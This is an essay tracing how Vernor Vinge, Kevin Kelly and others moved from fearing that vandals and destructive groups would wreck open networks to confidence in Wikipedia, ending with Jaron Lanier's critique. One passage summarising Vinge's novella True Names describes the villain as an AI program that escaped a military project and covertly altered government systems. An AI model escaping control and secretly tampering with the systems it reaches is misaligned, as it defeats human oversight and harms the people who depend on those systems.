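# From fear of destructive networks to confidence in Wikipedia: how views of internet collective intelligence changed

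## What does it mean to say that people on the internet could form a superhuman mind?

Collective intelligence is the capacity of a group to solve problems or produce knowledge. Juries and scientific fields have it to some degree. Since the early 1990s, some writers on the long-term future have gone further, claiming that people working together over computer networks might become an intelligence greater than any human's. Some of these writers also feared that malicious users would wreck such groups, or that the groups would turn destructive. Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia written by its readers, led several of them to revise these fears. The clearest example is Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction.

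Vinge set out the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993) argued that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

A superhuman mind is usually called a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition closely follows the wording of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts some well-organised groups among the possible cases. Vinge (2010), in notes for a talk at an AI conference, used a stricter standard, writing of creatures who would "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". Both definitions require breadth, so a pocket calculator doesn't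 qualify even though it is better than anyone at long division.

Vinge calls the arrival of such minds the technological singularity. He borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, where, as Vinge (2005) explained in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down or the rules change, though nothing has to become infinite. Part of his argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones again. Vinge added that animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection works, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. If other minds ran such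 trials even faster, human experience would no longer be a guide to what comes next. In his view, nobody can forecast events past that point, because the minds that shape them will surpass the forecasters' own.

### The paths Vinge listed

In 1993 Vinge named four ways in which this might come about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity;
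- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvements to the human intellect.

Vinge thought that most people, who imagine a superhuman mind as an AI project, were overlooking networks and interfaces. He grouped these together as "intelligence amplification" and expected this approach to be much easier than AI. Human beings come with the hardest development problems already solved, so building on them should take less work than finding out what a mind is and then constructing one. It could also happen without anyone deciding to pursue it. Vinge considered every improvement in people's ability to get information or pass it on a small gain over natural intelligence, though most of the engineers responsible did not see their work that way. He thought that a PhD with a good workstation could probably already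 get top marks on any written intelligence test.

Two of the research projects he recommended concern groups. He suggested that local networks could make teams more effective than their individual members, if designers treated the team as a "combination organism" and gave it something like rules of order. Software might keep the group on topic or separate members' expertise from their egos. He meant this only for working teams, and noted that in a political meeting the same automation would enforce the power of whoever made the rules. His other group project was to use the worldwide internet as a combined human and machine tool. This was progressing faster than anything else on his list, and he thought that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

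Vinge's example was Usenet, a system of discussion groups older than the web, in which participating computers passed users' messages to one another. He wrote that the computer systems of the day would break under their own complexity without the edge that the Usenet "group mind" gave the people who ran them. He did not describe how this worked, but it is easy to reconstruct. An administrator who met a fault that no manual covered would post a description of it, and someone on another continent who had fixed the same fault a month earlier would reply. Together, a newsgroup's readers knew how to fix many more faults than any one administrator did. Vinge came to use "group mind" for any set of people who use networks and software to act on problems as one unit.

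As evidence this is thin. It is one practitioner's impression, without measurement, of one kind of work, and a kind that short written answers suit unusually well. It does explain why he called the power of the internet "vastly underestimated". Someone who thinks of a network as a way to send messages will judge it by its speed and reach, and Vinge was judging it by what the correspondents could do together. He even took the anarchy of the net's growth as a sign of its potential. (The Usenet passage belongs to the NASA version of the paper. The slightly changed version that appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, *Technological Singularity* (1993), lacks it, along with the remark about reaching the singularity before anything else.)

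By 2005 Vinge had added "fine-grained distributed systems" to his list, and in 2008 he gave five scenarios in an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes. Machines, interfaces and biology remained on the list. In the "Internet Scenario", humanity with its networks, computers and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In "Digital Gaia", the network of embedded microprocessors becomes effective enough to count as one, and the definition leaves people out. Vinge described Digital Gaia in 2010 as networked sensors, logic and devices that act on the world, spread through all our artifacts and through ourselves, and he thought it a credible path. He also remarked that the human side of the internet path stops at a few billion people, however good the networks become,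 while the machine side has much more room to grow. This gives some reason to worry to anyone who hopes that the internet path will keep people in charge.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"People on the internet could form a superhuman mind" can mean at least three things:

- groups outperform their members at some tasks;
- a networked group could be superhuman in general, that is, better than any person at nearly everything;
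- the network itself could wake up, so that there is a new subject with a life or awareness of its own.

Suppose a dog goes missing and its owner posts a photograph to a chat group of three hundred neighbours. One neighbour saw it near the bakery at nine, another saw it by the canal at half past, and a third looks out of the window and sees it. No neighbour searching alone would have found the dog so quickly, so the group has outperformed each of its members. This worked because the task breaks into small observations that need little combining.

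General superiority would be much harder for the same three hundred people to achieve. They would have to do better than the ablest individual at work that is harder to divide, such as proving a hard theorem or composing a symphony. For the group to wake up, there would have to be something beyond the three hundred individual neighbours that also knows the dog is missing. Finding many more dogs would not show that such a thing exists.

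Intelligence and awareness are also independent, which the phrase "group mind" obscures. A group might surpass every person at everything without having any awareness of its own, and a network could conceivably be dimly aware but rather stupid.

Vinge did not separate the claim that groups can do some things their members cannot from the claims that they are generally superior or that they wake up. In 1993 he wrote of networks and users that "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity, which implies both general superiority and waking, but the Usenet example supports only the modest claim about tasks. The 2008 wording is more careful, since it requires only that humanity and its machines be effective enough to be considered a superhuman being. In the 2005 talk, Vinge listed the internet "itself" attaining life and intelligence as one path. He later said in the same talk that humanity as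 a whole is already "a greater-than-human source of wisdom", which technology can enlist a little at a time. This second idea does not require waking, and evidence about real online projects is most relevant to it. A successful encyclopedia is direct evidence that groups can do some things their members cannot, but it is only indirect evidence of general superiority and hardly any evidence of waking.

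### Earlier versions of the idea

The novelist H. G. Wells argued for a "world brain" in talks and essays from 1936 to 1938, collected in *World Brain* (1938). The Marginalian (2022) quotes him calling it "a sort of cerebrum for humanity", but he meant it to serve as a memory and a record of current reality. He wanted an encyclopedia of established knowledge, free of copyright and about forty volumes long according to Penguin Random House's *World Brain*, the publisher's account of a later edition. A large permanent staff would keep it up to date, and Wells hoped that a common stock of knowledge would lead to world peace. Slaw's *World Brain* reproduces a 1937 passage in which he welcomed copying technology because it would free the record from any single location at a time when destruction was becoming more frequent and less predictable. The fate of Paul Otlet's collection shows that his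 concern was reasonable. Otlet, a Belgian lawyer, had built a card index of the world's publications with over nine million entries by 1912, and *The Pursuit of the Universal Encyclopedia* recounts that many of the holdings disappeared when German forces occupied the building. Neither man planned to let readers write entries, so they did not have to worry about readers damaging the work.

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, wanted something closer to Vinge's effective teams. He dated his ambition to 1951, when he resolved to improve mankind's capability for dealing with its pressing problems and pictured people collaborating at displays connected to a computer. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) treated a person together with tools, language, methods and training as one system, and asked how to improve the whole. To explain how groups would benefit, Engelbart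 invented a character, Joe, who shows a visitor around a future laboratory. Joe's colleagues all work on one shared structure of linked statements. If two of them want the same passage, each takes a copy and they merge the results later. Anyone who disagrees with a statement attaches an objection to it, tagged as unresolved. Joe says that three people working this way seem more than three times as effective as one augmented person alone, and perhaps ten times as effective as three people without the computers. Engelbart presented these figures as fiction, but he did describe a way for a group to outperform its members without forming a new mind.

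Other writers meant the comparison with a living thing more literally. Heylighen (2012), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, traces the idea of society as an organism back to Aristotle. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer worked it out in detail but did not credit society with a mind of its own, arguing that consciousness is concentrated in one small part of an animal but spread through all the members of a society. In the twentieth century the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin did not share this reservation and foresaw a single "thinking envelope" around the earth. The physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain", and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress then applied the idea to the internet. Mayer-Kress held that complex systems tend to reorganise at a higher level once their parts are numerous enough and communicate fast enough, and he compared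 the brain's neurons, which he put at 10 billion, with a world population of almost 10 billion. The similarity in numbers gives no reason to think that the threshold lies there, or that what forms above it is a mind rather than, say, an economy. Heylighen himself uses "global brain" more modestly, as a metaphor for the network of people, computers and stored knowledge that solves problems without anyone controlling it.

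The biologist Gregory Stock published *Metaman* in September 1993, six months after Vinge's symposium. He argued that humanity and its technology have become a global superorganism in which people are like the cells of an animal. WorldCat's summary of *Metaman* describes the superorganism as "an actual living creature" rather than a metaphor. In *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, a review of the book, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that half a billion years ago some single-celled creatures in loose social contact happened to become tightly interdependent. The resulting animals live far longer than their cells and can do far more. Stock thinks that trade, transport and communication have recently made people interdependent in the same way.

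Even if he is right about the interdependence, a living thing need not be intelligent. A tree is alive but doesn't think, and a world of specialised and closely linked people could be a superorganism without being smarter than any one person. The analogy also overlooks that the users of a network need not share a descent or an interest, whereas the cells of a body share a descent and, except in cancer, an interest.

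### Wikis and Wikipedia

A wiki is a website whose readers can edit its pages directly in their browsers. The software normally keeps the earlier versions of each page, so a reader who dislikes a change can revert it by restoring an earlier version. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started Wikipedia in 2001, following a project called Nupedia. In March 2000, Wales had written to Nupedia's mailing list that he dreamed of getting an encyclopedia to schoolhouses across the world for the cost of printing. By 2010, according to Heylighen, the English edition had over three million articles, and there were smaller editions in more than 200 other languages. He thought Wikipedia was approaching the world memory that Otlet and Wells had imagined, though it was still far from an active, autonomous global brain.

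Wells had counted on a paid and permanent staff, but Wikipedia depends on open collaboration, in which contributors who largely select themselves work together to produce a shared good. Because editing is open to everyone, experts can correct an article, but anyone else can also ruin it.

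## Why did people expect open networks to be wrecked or to turn destructive?

Writers of the 1980s and 1990s had two different worries about people joined by networks. One was that a few malicious users might sabotage what many others had built. The other was that networks would strengthen groups whose purpose is to do harm. Either worry could be right without the other. Preventing vandalism of an encyclopedia would not stop a gang from planning robberies by encrypted mail, and bored teenagers might delete articles even if there were no gangs.

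### The argument that sabotage wins

Vinge gave the worry about sabotage a compact form in the notes for *Technology and New Populisms*, a talk at a computing conference. Vinge (2010) divided people into Makers, who use technology to build, and Breakers, who use it to destroy. The Breakers may be few, he wrote, but "it's always easier to break things than to make things", and this makes up for their small numbers. By then he had come to doubt that the Breakers would win. He did not set the argument out in steps, but it needs something like the following:

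1. Breaking a thing takes less effort than making it.
2. A network lets each attacker reach everything connected to it.
3. Some people destroy good works simply because they can.
4. So open projects will fail as they grow.

The first premise is plausible because very few arrangements of words make a good article on, say, the Peloponnesian War, and an enormous number make a bad one. A writer has to find one of the good ones, while any of the bad ones will do for a vandal, who therefore needs no skill and hardly any time. But destroying something is not always easier than creating it. Once a book has sold ten thousand copies, destroying every copy is much harder than writing the book was, which is why Wells welcomed copying technology.

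The third premise matters because defenders have more options against people with other motives. They can stop someone who defaces pages for money by making it unprofitable, and someone with a grievance might accept a concession. Neither approach works on a person who enjoys the damage.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without further assumptions. Suppose one user in a hundred is a Breaker, and each Breaker destroys twenty times as much in an hour as a Maker produces. For every hundred users, the Makers add 99 units of work and the Breaker removes 20, so the project grows, and at the same rate per user whether it has a hundred users or a million. More generally, if *p* is the share of Breakers and *k* is the amount one Breaker destroys for each unit one Maker adds, the project grows as long as *pk* is less than 1 − *p*, regardless of the number of users.

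Growth is therefore fatal only if *p* or *k* rises with size, and both could. A famous site may attract people who want an audience for their vandalism, which raises *p*. If one attacker can damage the entire work at once, *k* rises as the work gets bigger, which is why the premise about reach matters. The argument also compares the effort of breaking something with the effort of making it, but a project that has kept a copy only has to restore it.

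### The worm and the spammers

The early internet gave some evidence of how far one person's program could spread. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. Such programs are called worms, a term that *True Risks?*, the historian Abbate's essay on early fiction about cyberspace, connects with John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). Morris's worm checked whether a machine already had a copy. An administrator could have kept it out by faking a "yes", so Morris had the worm install itself one time in seven regardless of the answer. This was so often that copies piled up until the machines were too busy to do anything else. The usual estimate is that the worm infected about six thousand computers, or a tenth of the internet, though that figure was little better than a guess.

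One student did this in one evening, apparently without intending to stop anyone's work. The incident supports the premise about reach quite strongly, and it also suggests that an attacker on a network can do great harm by mistake. It supports the conclusion much less, because the worm deleted no files, and within days programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere had taken it apart and circulated repairs.

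Usenet, which Vinge had cited in 1993 as an example of a working group mind, fared worse. In April 1994 two immigration lawyers in Arizona, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, posted an advertisement for their help with the American green card lottery to thousands of newsgroups at once. The advertisement cost them almost nothing to send, but it wasted readers' time. Other advertisers followed. Volunteers removed spam by sending special messages that cancelled earlier ones, but anyone could forge a cancellation, and some people did so to silence their opponents.

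Over the following decade many users left Usenet for web forums and other places with moderators. It is hard to say how much of this was due to spam, because the web was also easier to use and a flood of newcomers had been straining the customs of the older newsgroups since 1993. Usenet is still the best early example of an open system whose growth attracted abuse that it could not control. It differs from the case in Vinge's argument because spammers want customers and have no wish to destroy anything. A newsgroup is also a stream of messages, so its readers had no shared text to maintain. Vinge remarked in the 2010 notes that the world "never even saw spam coming", which suggests that the forecasters of the period were worrying about more dramatic attacks.

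### Vandals and liars in Vinge's fiction

In Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), federal agents catch Roger Pollack, a novelist who breaks into databases under the name Mr. Slippery, and force him to help them against a more dangerous intruder. They call people like Pollack "vandals". An official explains that the vandals are powerful because there are so many of them. One vandal has cut tax revenue by three percent in a year, and the official suspects that tens of thousands of others get away with small frauds. He thinks they would be a greater threat than nuclear terrorists if their "petty individualism" didn't keep them acting alone.

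Pollack has to hide a smile at the official's speech. He has read enough secret memos to know that the government sincerely believes the danger lies in the number of intruders. He thinks the government is badly wrong, because a few of the intruders are far more capable than officials suppose. Quoting the speech as Vinge's own view would therefore be a mistake.

The dangerous intruder, called the Mailman, frightens the officials much more than the vandals do because he wants control. He has altered the programs by which the government allocates resources and applies its laws. Investigators can directly check only the older departments, where they find that he has tampered with about thirty percent of the programs. They noticed only because part of an agency that sets standards for screws kept its main records on paper. The Mailman does more harm than the vandals because he leaves everything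 running. As Abbate recounts, he turns out to be an AI program that has escaped from a military project, and Pollack and another hacker defeat him.

The targets here are government databases, not a work that the public builds together. The hackers' community, the Coven, survives by keeping strangers out. A visitor has to find the way through a simulated swamp, and the network ejects anyone who lacks the skill. A wiki depends on letting strangers in. Abbate notes that none of the early novels about cyberspace had users sharing material with strangers through anything like a wiki, and she suggests that the novelists expected the inhabitants to be computer experts. They can't have expected vandals to ruin a kind of project they had not imagined.

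In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge moved closer to the real internet. Its characters use an interstellar network and have a proverb about it, "It's not called the Net of a Million Lies for nothing", which is also the title of a 2025 piece from The Volokh Conspiracy. Vinge had Usenet in mind, and a reviewer for Reactor who had read the novel before going online in May 1994 recognised Usenet as soon as she saw it. In a 2003 Slashdot review, also titled *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Meadows describes hundreds of civilisations posting hundreds of millions of messages a day, with no way for readers to tell what species a writer belongs to. As a malign intelligence called the Blight spreads through the galaxy, the writers argue about whether humans are its tools and whether to wipe them out.

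Here the danger comes from the discussion itself, because a large audience with bad information might talk itself into a massacre even if nobody breaks the network. Vinge also considered the fragility of networks. In a working note on a scene where failures spread through connected computer systems, he wondered how many readers in 1992 would find such apparently unrelated breakdowns plausible. He guessed that after 1996 or so they might be a news cliché.

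### Networks as weapons

Tim May, a physicist who had worked at Intel, read *True Names* in 1986 and came away optimistic that strong encryption would let people talk and trade under lasting pseudonyms that no government could trace. He wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in 1988, and later became a central member of the Cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who wanted to build the necessary tools. In the manifesto, May conceded that anonymous markets would serve thieves and extortionists and might even make a market in assassinations possible, but he argued that they would spread anyway. He agreed with the pessimists about what networks would make possible, but did not think it was a good enough reason to want governments in control.

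He did have a partial answer to bad behaviour. As Abbate explains it, people who have spent years building a reputation under a pseudonym have a reason to protect it. This is plausible for traders, and it is roughly how the Coven works. It would do little to protect an open encyclopedia, because a vandal can take a new name every time and has no reputation to lose.

John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, analysts connected with the RAND Corporation, introduced the term "netwar" in 1993. They meant conflict, mostly short of conventional war, in which small, scattered groups use modern communications to coordinate without a central command. Such a network may have no headquarters for an opponent to bomb or bribe. They applied the idea to terrorists and criminal gangs, and also to activists such as the foreign supporters of the Zapatista rebels in Mexico. They concluded that governments would have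 to learn to form their own networks. Their theory holds that networks have an advantage over hierarchies, and this would apply equally to a relief effort. It therefore supports the claim that destructive groups will become stronger, but not that they will become stronger than constructive ones.

Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which *Wired* published in April 2000, is gloomier. Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued that the great weapons of the twentieth century had needed rare materials and a state's resources, but that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might need only knowledge. Anything that copied itself could then spread without help from whoever released it. He wanted people to give up some lines of research. In about 1998, Vinge had expressed a similar fear that smaller groups might get weapons of mass destruction. Networks matter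 to Joy's argument mainly because they spread knowledge, so the success or failure of any one online project has little bearing on it.

Vinge also considered the possibility that a group mind might itself be the danger. Near the end of his 1993 paper, he admitted that he could not show, as he had hoped, that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI. One of the paper's informal reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from nothing might be more benign. He noted that even an internet that wakes up along with all of humanity, and so shares the benefits with everyone, can look like a nightmare. He cited *Vacuum Flowers*, a novel by Michael Swanwick in which a single mind has absorbed the population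 of Earth.

### Vinge's history of opinion

In the 2010 notes Vinge placed these ideas in a history of what people had thought technology would do to freedom:

- Until about 1984, the dominant picture was that of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which technology allows the state to crush freedom for ever.
- From 1984 until near the end of the century, the opposite view grew more popular. Computer networks would raise individuals above the state, as in May's manifesto.
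- Since the late 1990s, some people have expected governments and media companies to regain control. Vinge's example is *The Digital Imprimatur* (2003) by John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, who described how digital certificates and locked-down hardware could make everyone's activity on the internet traceable.

Vinge thought that the future would probably match none of the three.

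These stages are a useful rough guide, but they overlap a good deal. *The Shockwave Rider* had already pitted a lone hacker against a manipulative government in 1975. *True Names* also falls in the Orwellian period, though its heroes spend much of it outwitting the state. In 1995, when individuals were supposedly gaining power, Leonard Foner of the MIT Media Lab warned that without strong cryptography for the general public there would be "a panopticon of unimaginable proportions". Foner's essay appeared in the collection *True Names and the Opening of the Cyberspace Frontier* (2001), which also included one by May. According to the Slashdot reviewer michael, the contributors expected society to end up with either pervasive surveillance or something like May's anarchy, because they thought any position in between was unstable.

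Vinge's introduction to the collection, signed in August 1999, shows how the fear of destructive groups could lead to the fear of the state. He was unsure whether networks would help or hurt freedom, and thought that things could easily go May's way. But he took seriously the terrorist among the "Four Horsemen", privacy campaigners' joking name for the stock villains whom governments invoke to justify surveillance. He wrote that "just a few really ghastly terrorist incidents" could turn public opinion towards strict controls. The worst case he imagined was a government with mandatory control over part of every communicating microchip. On this view, a destructive group could do lasting damage to an open network without winning or even surviving. When the review appeared in January 2002, after the attacks of 11 September, michael thought that the prediction had already come true.

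May's own forecast has proved less accurate. Abbate observes that strong encryption became widely available, but the public did not reject the rule of law and governments could still enforce it. For the question of open projects, it matters more that all three stages are about who holds power over whom. People could hold any of these opinions about freedom without having a view on whether strangers can keep a shared text in good order.

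### Did fear come first and hope later?

What Vinge wrote and said in the 1990s doesn't fit very well with the idea that he dreaded vandals then and became more hopeful when Wikipedia survived. In his 1993 paper, he treated the anarchy of the net as evidence of its potential. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 interview with Kelly for *Wired*, he called technology "close enough to being out of control" that human intervention was a weakening constraint, but he did not mention people wrecking shared projects. An essay he wrote in 1996 for a science fiction convention is hopeful. It notes that bacteria exchange genes across an immense range of types, so the losers' solutions remain in use. He imagined that networked minds might compete in the same way, with the losers continuing to take part.

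In 1999, Vernor Vinge agreed in Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* that open-source software, which thousands of programmers write together over the internet, gave hope that collective intelligence was increasing. He said the net was removing the "frictions" that had kept people from collaborating. Yet he later said that in about 2000 he would probably have expected friction from the Breakers to cripple something like Wikipedia.

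That recollection is the only direct evidence that Vinge doubted such projects, and it is weaker than it first appears. Wikipedia did not exist until 2001, so he was reporting what he would have said about a kind of project he may never have considered. He also had some reason to exaggerate the change in his views if he wanted to explain why he had become more hopeful. On the other hand, people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, and Vinge remembered his as different. The evidence for his fear of destructive groups doesn't depend on his memory, because he expressed it in print from 1992 onwards.

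The two remarks about friction can also both be true. A network may make it easier for willing people to work together and for others to interfere. Open-source software has a defence against interference that a wiki lacks, because although anyone may propose a change to a typical open-source program, a few maintainers decide whether to accept it. Without contradicting himself, Vinge could have admired that arrangement in 1999 and expected disaster from a project that let strangers change the published version directly.

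## Who changed their minds, and what changed them?

Vinge praised Wikipedia in print four years before he said it had changed his mind. He dedicated his novel *Rainbows End* (2006), which imagines the internet of 2025, to "the Internet-based cognitive tools that are changing our lives", and named Wikipedia, Google and eBay. When Mike Godwin asked about the dedication in *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview in Reason, Vinge replied that he saw the internet of the time as a test bed for coordinating people, databases and computers. He hoped these sites were early signs of something much more spectacular. All three depend on small contributions from a great many people, who edit articles, link to pages or bid in auctions. Vinge said nothing about vandals, so the dedication shows enthusiasm but not a change of view.

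In a similar essay from March 2006, *The creativity machine*, Vinge (2006) described the internet as the sum of a few hundred million computers, the system connecting them and some millions of people. He thought it had already changed science, mostly by making it easier for researchers to collaborate.

In the *Reason* interview, Vinge also made a political argument. He said that governments want to use technology to control people, but a modern economy needs millions of happy, creative people, so governments have an interest in giving them at least an illusion of freedom. He argued that these people are more diverse and resourceful than any government, and that the illusion may have to come closer to real freedom than any earlier society did. It might then satisfy "a new kind of populism", based on deep knowledge, constant vigilance and a self-interest broad enough to count as tolerance.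 Vinge used "populism" in an unusual sense, to mean ordinary people acting together in large numbers through networks.

Wikipedia became part of this argument in February 2007, when Vinge gave a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, on what might happen if the singularity never came. According to the foundation's summary, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), one of his scenarios was a "Golden Age" of enlightened populism, with the kind of tolerance and wise self-interest already found in Wikipedia. Vinge's own notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), don't mention Wikipedia. He wrote that people who have hope, information and communication quickly start to behave "with wisdom exceeding the elites". He may have added the example while speaking, or the writer of the summary may have supplied it. Vinge found the Golden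 Age much less plausible than a long cycle of disasters and recoveries.

### What Vinge took back

Vinge described his change of mind in the 2010 notes on new populisms. He wrote that ten years earlier he would have been "fairly skeptical" that a broad populism could prevail against the Breakers, and that he probably would have said that "Breaker friction would cripple inventions like Wikipedia". He now thought Wikipedia's success so far was remarkable, but cautioned that it was "still a story in progress" and that abuse might yet do it terrible damage.

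Vinge took back one prediction about one kind of project. He kept the premises that had made it seem reasonable, and still thought that technology almost always gives bad actors more power. If those premises are true and Wikipedia has still done well, the old argument must have left something out. Vinge suggested that the missing factor was what a very broad group of well-meaning people could do.

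He repeated the passage in a 2012 talk with few changes, keeping the words "ten years ago". That moves his old opinion from about 2000 to about 2002, when Wikipedia already existed. The date is evidently too approximate to rely on heavily.

In the 2012 talk Vinge also described a second change of mind, unrelated to Breakers. Perry (2013), in *Vernor Vinge on Technological Unemployment*, quotes him as saying that he used to dismiss the human contribution in the long run. Until about six weeks before the talk, he had also been "in a tailspin" about what would happen to people who could not compete economically. Preparing the talk cheered him up, because he realised that the world already had seven billion human-level intelligences who could now work together wherever they lived.

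Years earlier, someone at a corporate research centre had asked him whether the average person had the motivation or talent to be of use. He could now answer yes, with caveats, and gave the people who write Wikipedia as one example. He admitted that this was "intuition" and that such people might be a small minority of humanity. Perry pointed out that Wikipedia and Foldit, a game whose players work on protein problems, don't pay their contributors, so they are weak evidence that this kind of work could replace lost jobs.

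### Why a broad populism might help the Makers

In his 2010 notes, Vinge distinguished narrow populisms, such as consumer cooperatives and gangs, from broad ones, which have tens of millions to billions of serious participants drawn from a wide range of humanity. He considered a nationalistic version in a large country very dangerous, but he thought a broad and good-natured populism might be the only thing with both the "grand outlook" and the "attention to detail" that the Makers need.

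He did not spell out how breadth helps defence, but the reason is probably that a Breaker needs to find only one weak point, so the defenders have to watch everything. A central authority can see the whole system but can't inspect every corner of it. A beekeepers' club would quickly spot a false statement about queen bees, but has no reason to care about the rest of the encyclopedia. Vinge believed that most people are good-hearted and mainly want to get on with their own pursuits. Networks reward them at once for taking part constructively, because their questions get answered and their problems get solved. Networks also connect groups that would otherwise ignore or dislike one another, and let everyone see the big picture, so each person can look after a small area and still understand why the whole matters. In the earlier model of Makers and Breakers, more watchers reduce *k*, the damage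 each Breaker does, because less work is destroyed when repairs come sooner.

Vinge asked whether this was "just wishful thinking", and there are at least two reasons to worry that it was. First, people who are busy with their own gardens may be good-hearted without being vigilant. Second, Wikipedia is too small to be a broad populism by his definition. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler, writing in Edge's *Responses to Jaron Lanier’s essay* (2006), called it the product of tens of thousands of mostly well-intentioned people, and Vinge's minimum is about a thousand times larger. Wikipedia's success suggests that a fairly small and self-selected group can hold off the Breakers, which is encouraging for Makers but gives little support to the idea that breadth saves them.

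### Kelly and Nielsen

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, who had interviewed Vinge in 1995, described a more dramatic change. *Edge*, an online magazine where scientists and writers debate, asks its contributors a question every year, and Kelly suggested asking what they had changed their minds about. In his own answer, *Believing the Impossible*, Kelly (2008) wrote that Wikipedia had overturned much of what he believed about human nature and knowledge. He had been sure that bored young people would ruin an encyclopedia that anyone could edit, and he had expected even honest contributors to exaggerate and misremember. He had also believed that data becomes knowledge only if someone deliberately applies a lot of intelligence to it.

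Kelly had better grounds for his pessimism than most people, because he had spent twenty years online and had taken part in several attempts at leaderless group writing, all of which produced "forgettable trash". He changed his mind because Wikipedia kept improving. He attributed this to the revert function, which makes it easier to restore a damaged text than to damage it. Another Edge contributor wrote that, if asked in 2000 whether something like Wikipedia was possible, they would have answered "absolutely not".

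Kelly called himself "a fairly steady individualist" whom Wikipedia had led towards a more social outlook, but he was already enthusiastic about networks. Kelly (1994), in *The Electronic Hive*, had urged the readers of *Harper's* to embrace them. In *The Bottom is Not Enough*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium, he recalled that he had made an exhaustive case for decentralised systems in his book *Out of Control*. He had doubted whether strangers could write a reliable text without an editor.

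Kelly was also inconsistent about how much control Wikipedia needs. In the 2006 Edge debate, he wrote that it has an elite at its centre and much more deliberate design than one first notices. He also suggested that the model might not be good for much besides universal encyclopedias. But in his 2008 answer he called Wikipedia's bureaucracy so small "as to be invisible". The 2006 account is more careful, and it makes Wikipedia less surprising, since an encyclopedia with an elite and a design is closer to what the younger Kelly would have thought possible.

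Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about how the internet changes science, changed his mind about how computers would augment intelligence. In *Why Augmenting Collective Intelligence is Easier than Augmenting Individual Intelligence*, Nielsen (2008) recalled that when he first heard about intelligence augmentation in the early 1990s, he imagined one person handing more and more mental work to a computer. By 2008 he thought progress on collective intelligence had been spectacular, while progress on individual intelligence had been slow. He would sooner give up his calculator than Google.

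Nielsen's explanation depends on how people communicate, not on human nature. People who work together have to express their thoughts in symbols that others can understand, and software can process those symbols, whereas it has no access to silent thoughts. Google, for instance, extracts useful information from the links that people put between web pages. Nielsen conceded that Google serves one person at a time, so he was using "collective" broadly, but he thought the argument also held for groups in the narrower sense. His examples included Linux, Wikipedia and a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a large number of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Kasparov won, so the game shows a crowd playing well but not better than the best individual. Nielsen's account doesn't involve malicious users, so he shouldn't be counted among the people who feared vandals until Wikipedia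 changed their minds.

### Lanier's objection and the replies to it

In May 2006, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, made the best-known attack on this growing confidence. Lanier (2006), in *Digital Maoism*, said he objected less to Wikipedia than to the importance people gave it. He began with his own Wikipedia biography, which described him as a film director because he had once made a short experimental film, shown once at a festival. Whenever someone corrected the entry, somebody else restored the mistake within a day. Two reporters had recently asked him about his film career.

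His more serious complaint would apply even if every article were accurate. Readers learn a lot from knowing who wrote something and where it appeared, and Wikipedia removes most of that information. Much of its technical material was already on the web, in pages by identifiable people at universities and laboratories. Wikipedia's contributors copied or rewrote it, and search engines then sent readers to the new version, where they could find the same facts without the author's voice.

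Lanier did not think that groups are always stupid. If students guess the number of jellybeans in a jar, their average is often remarkably accurate. He proposed that a group is likely to be smart if it meets three conditions:

- it does not define its own questions;
- a simple result, such as a single number, can show how good an answer is;
- individuals have a large part in controlling the quality of the information it receives.

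If any of these is missing, he thought, the group becomes unreliable or worse. He feared that institutions were ignoring the conditions because a wiki lets everyone avoid responsibility for a decision. He also feared that groups would do much worse than make bad decisions. He called a hive mind on autopilot "a cruel idiot", cited Maoist, fascist and religious outbursts as precedents, and saw no reason why the internet couldn't produce new ones. Wikipedia's ability to survive vandalism does little to answer this fear that groups will turn destructive.

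*Edge* published a long set of replies to Lanier's essay, including one from the researchers Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who looked up what had happened to his Wikipedia biography. Someone without a user name had inserted increasingly frustrated complaints into the article, including "This is Jaron — really", and another reader had evidently taken him for a vandal. Wikipedia already had a guideline warning editors about this situation. After the essay appeared, people on the article's discussion page proposed removing the film career. Viégas and Wattenberg added that a small group of recognisable editors maintains most pages, and that these editors sign their arguments. Their defence is good, but the incident also shows that editors who are quick to undo damage will sometimes undo a correction.

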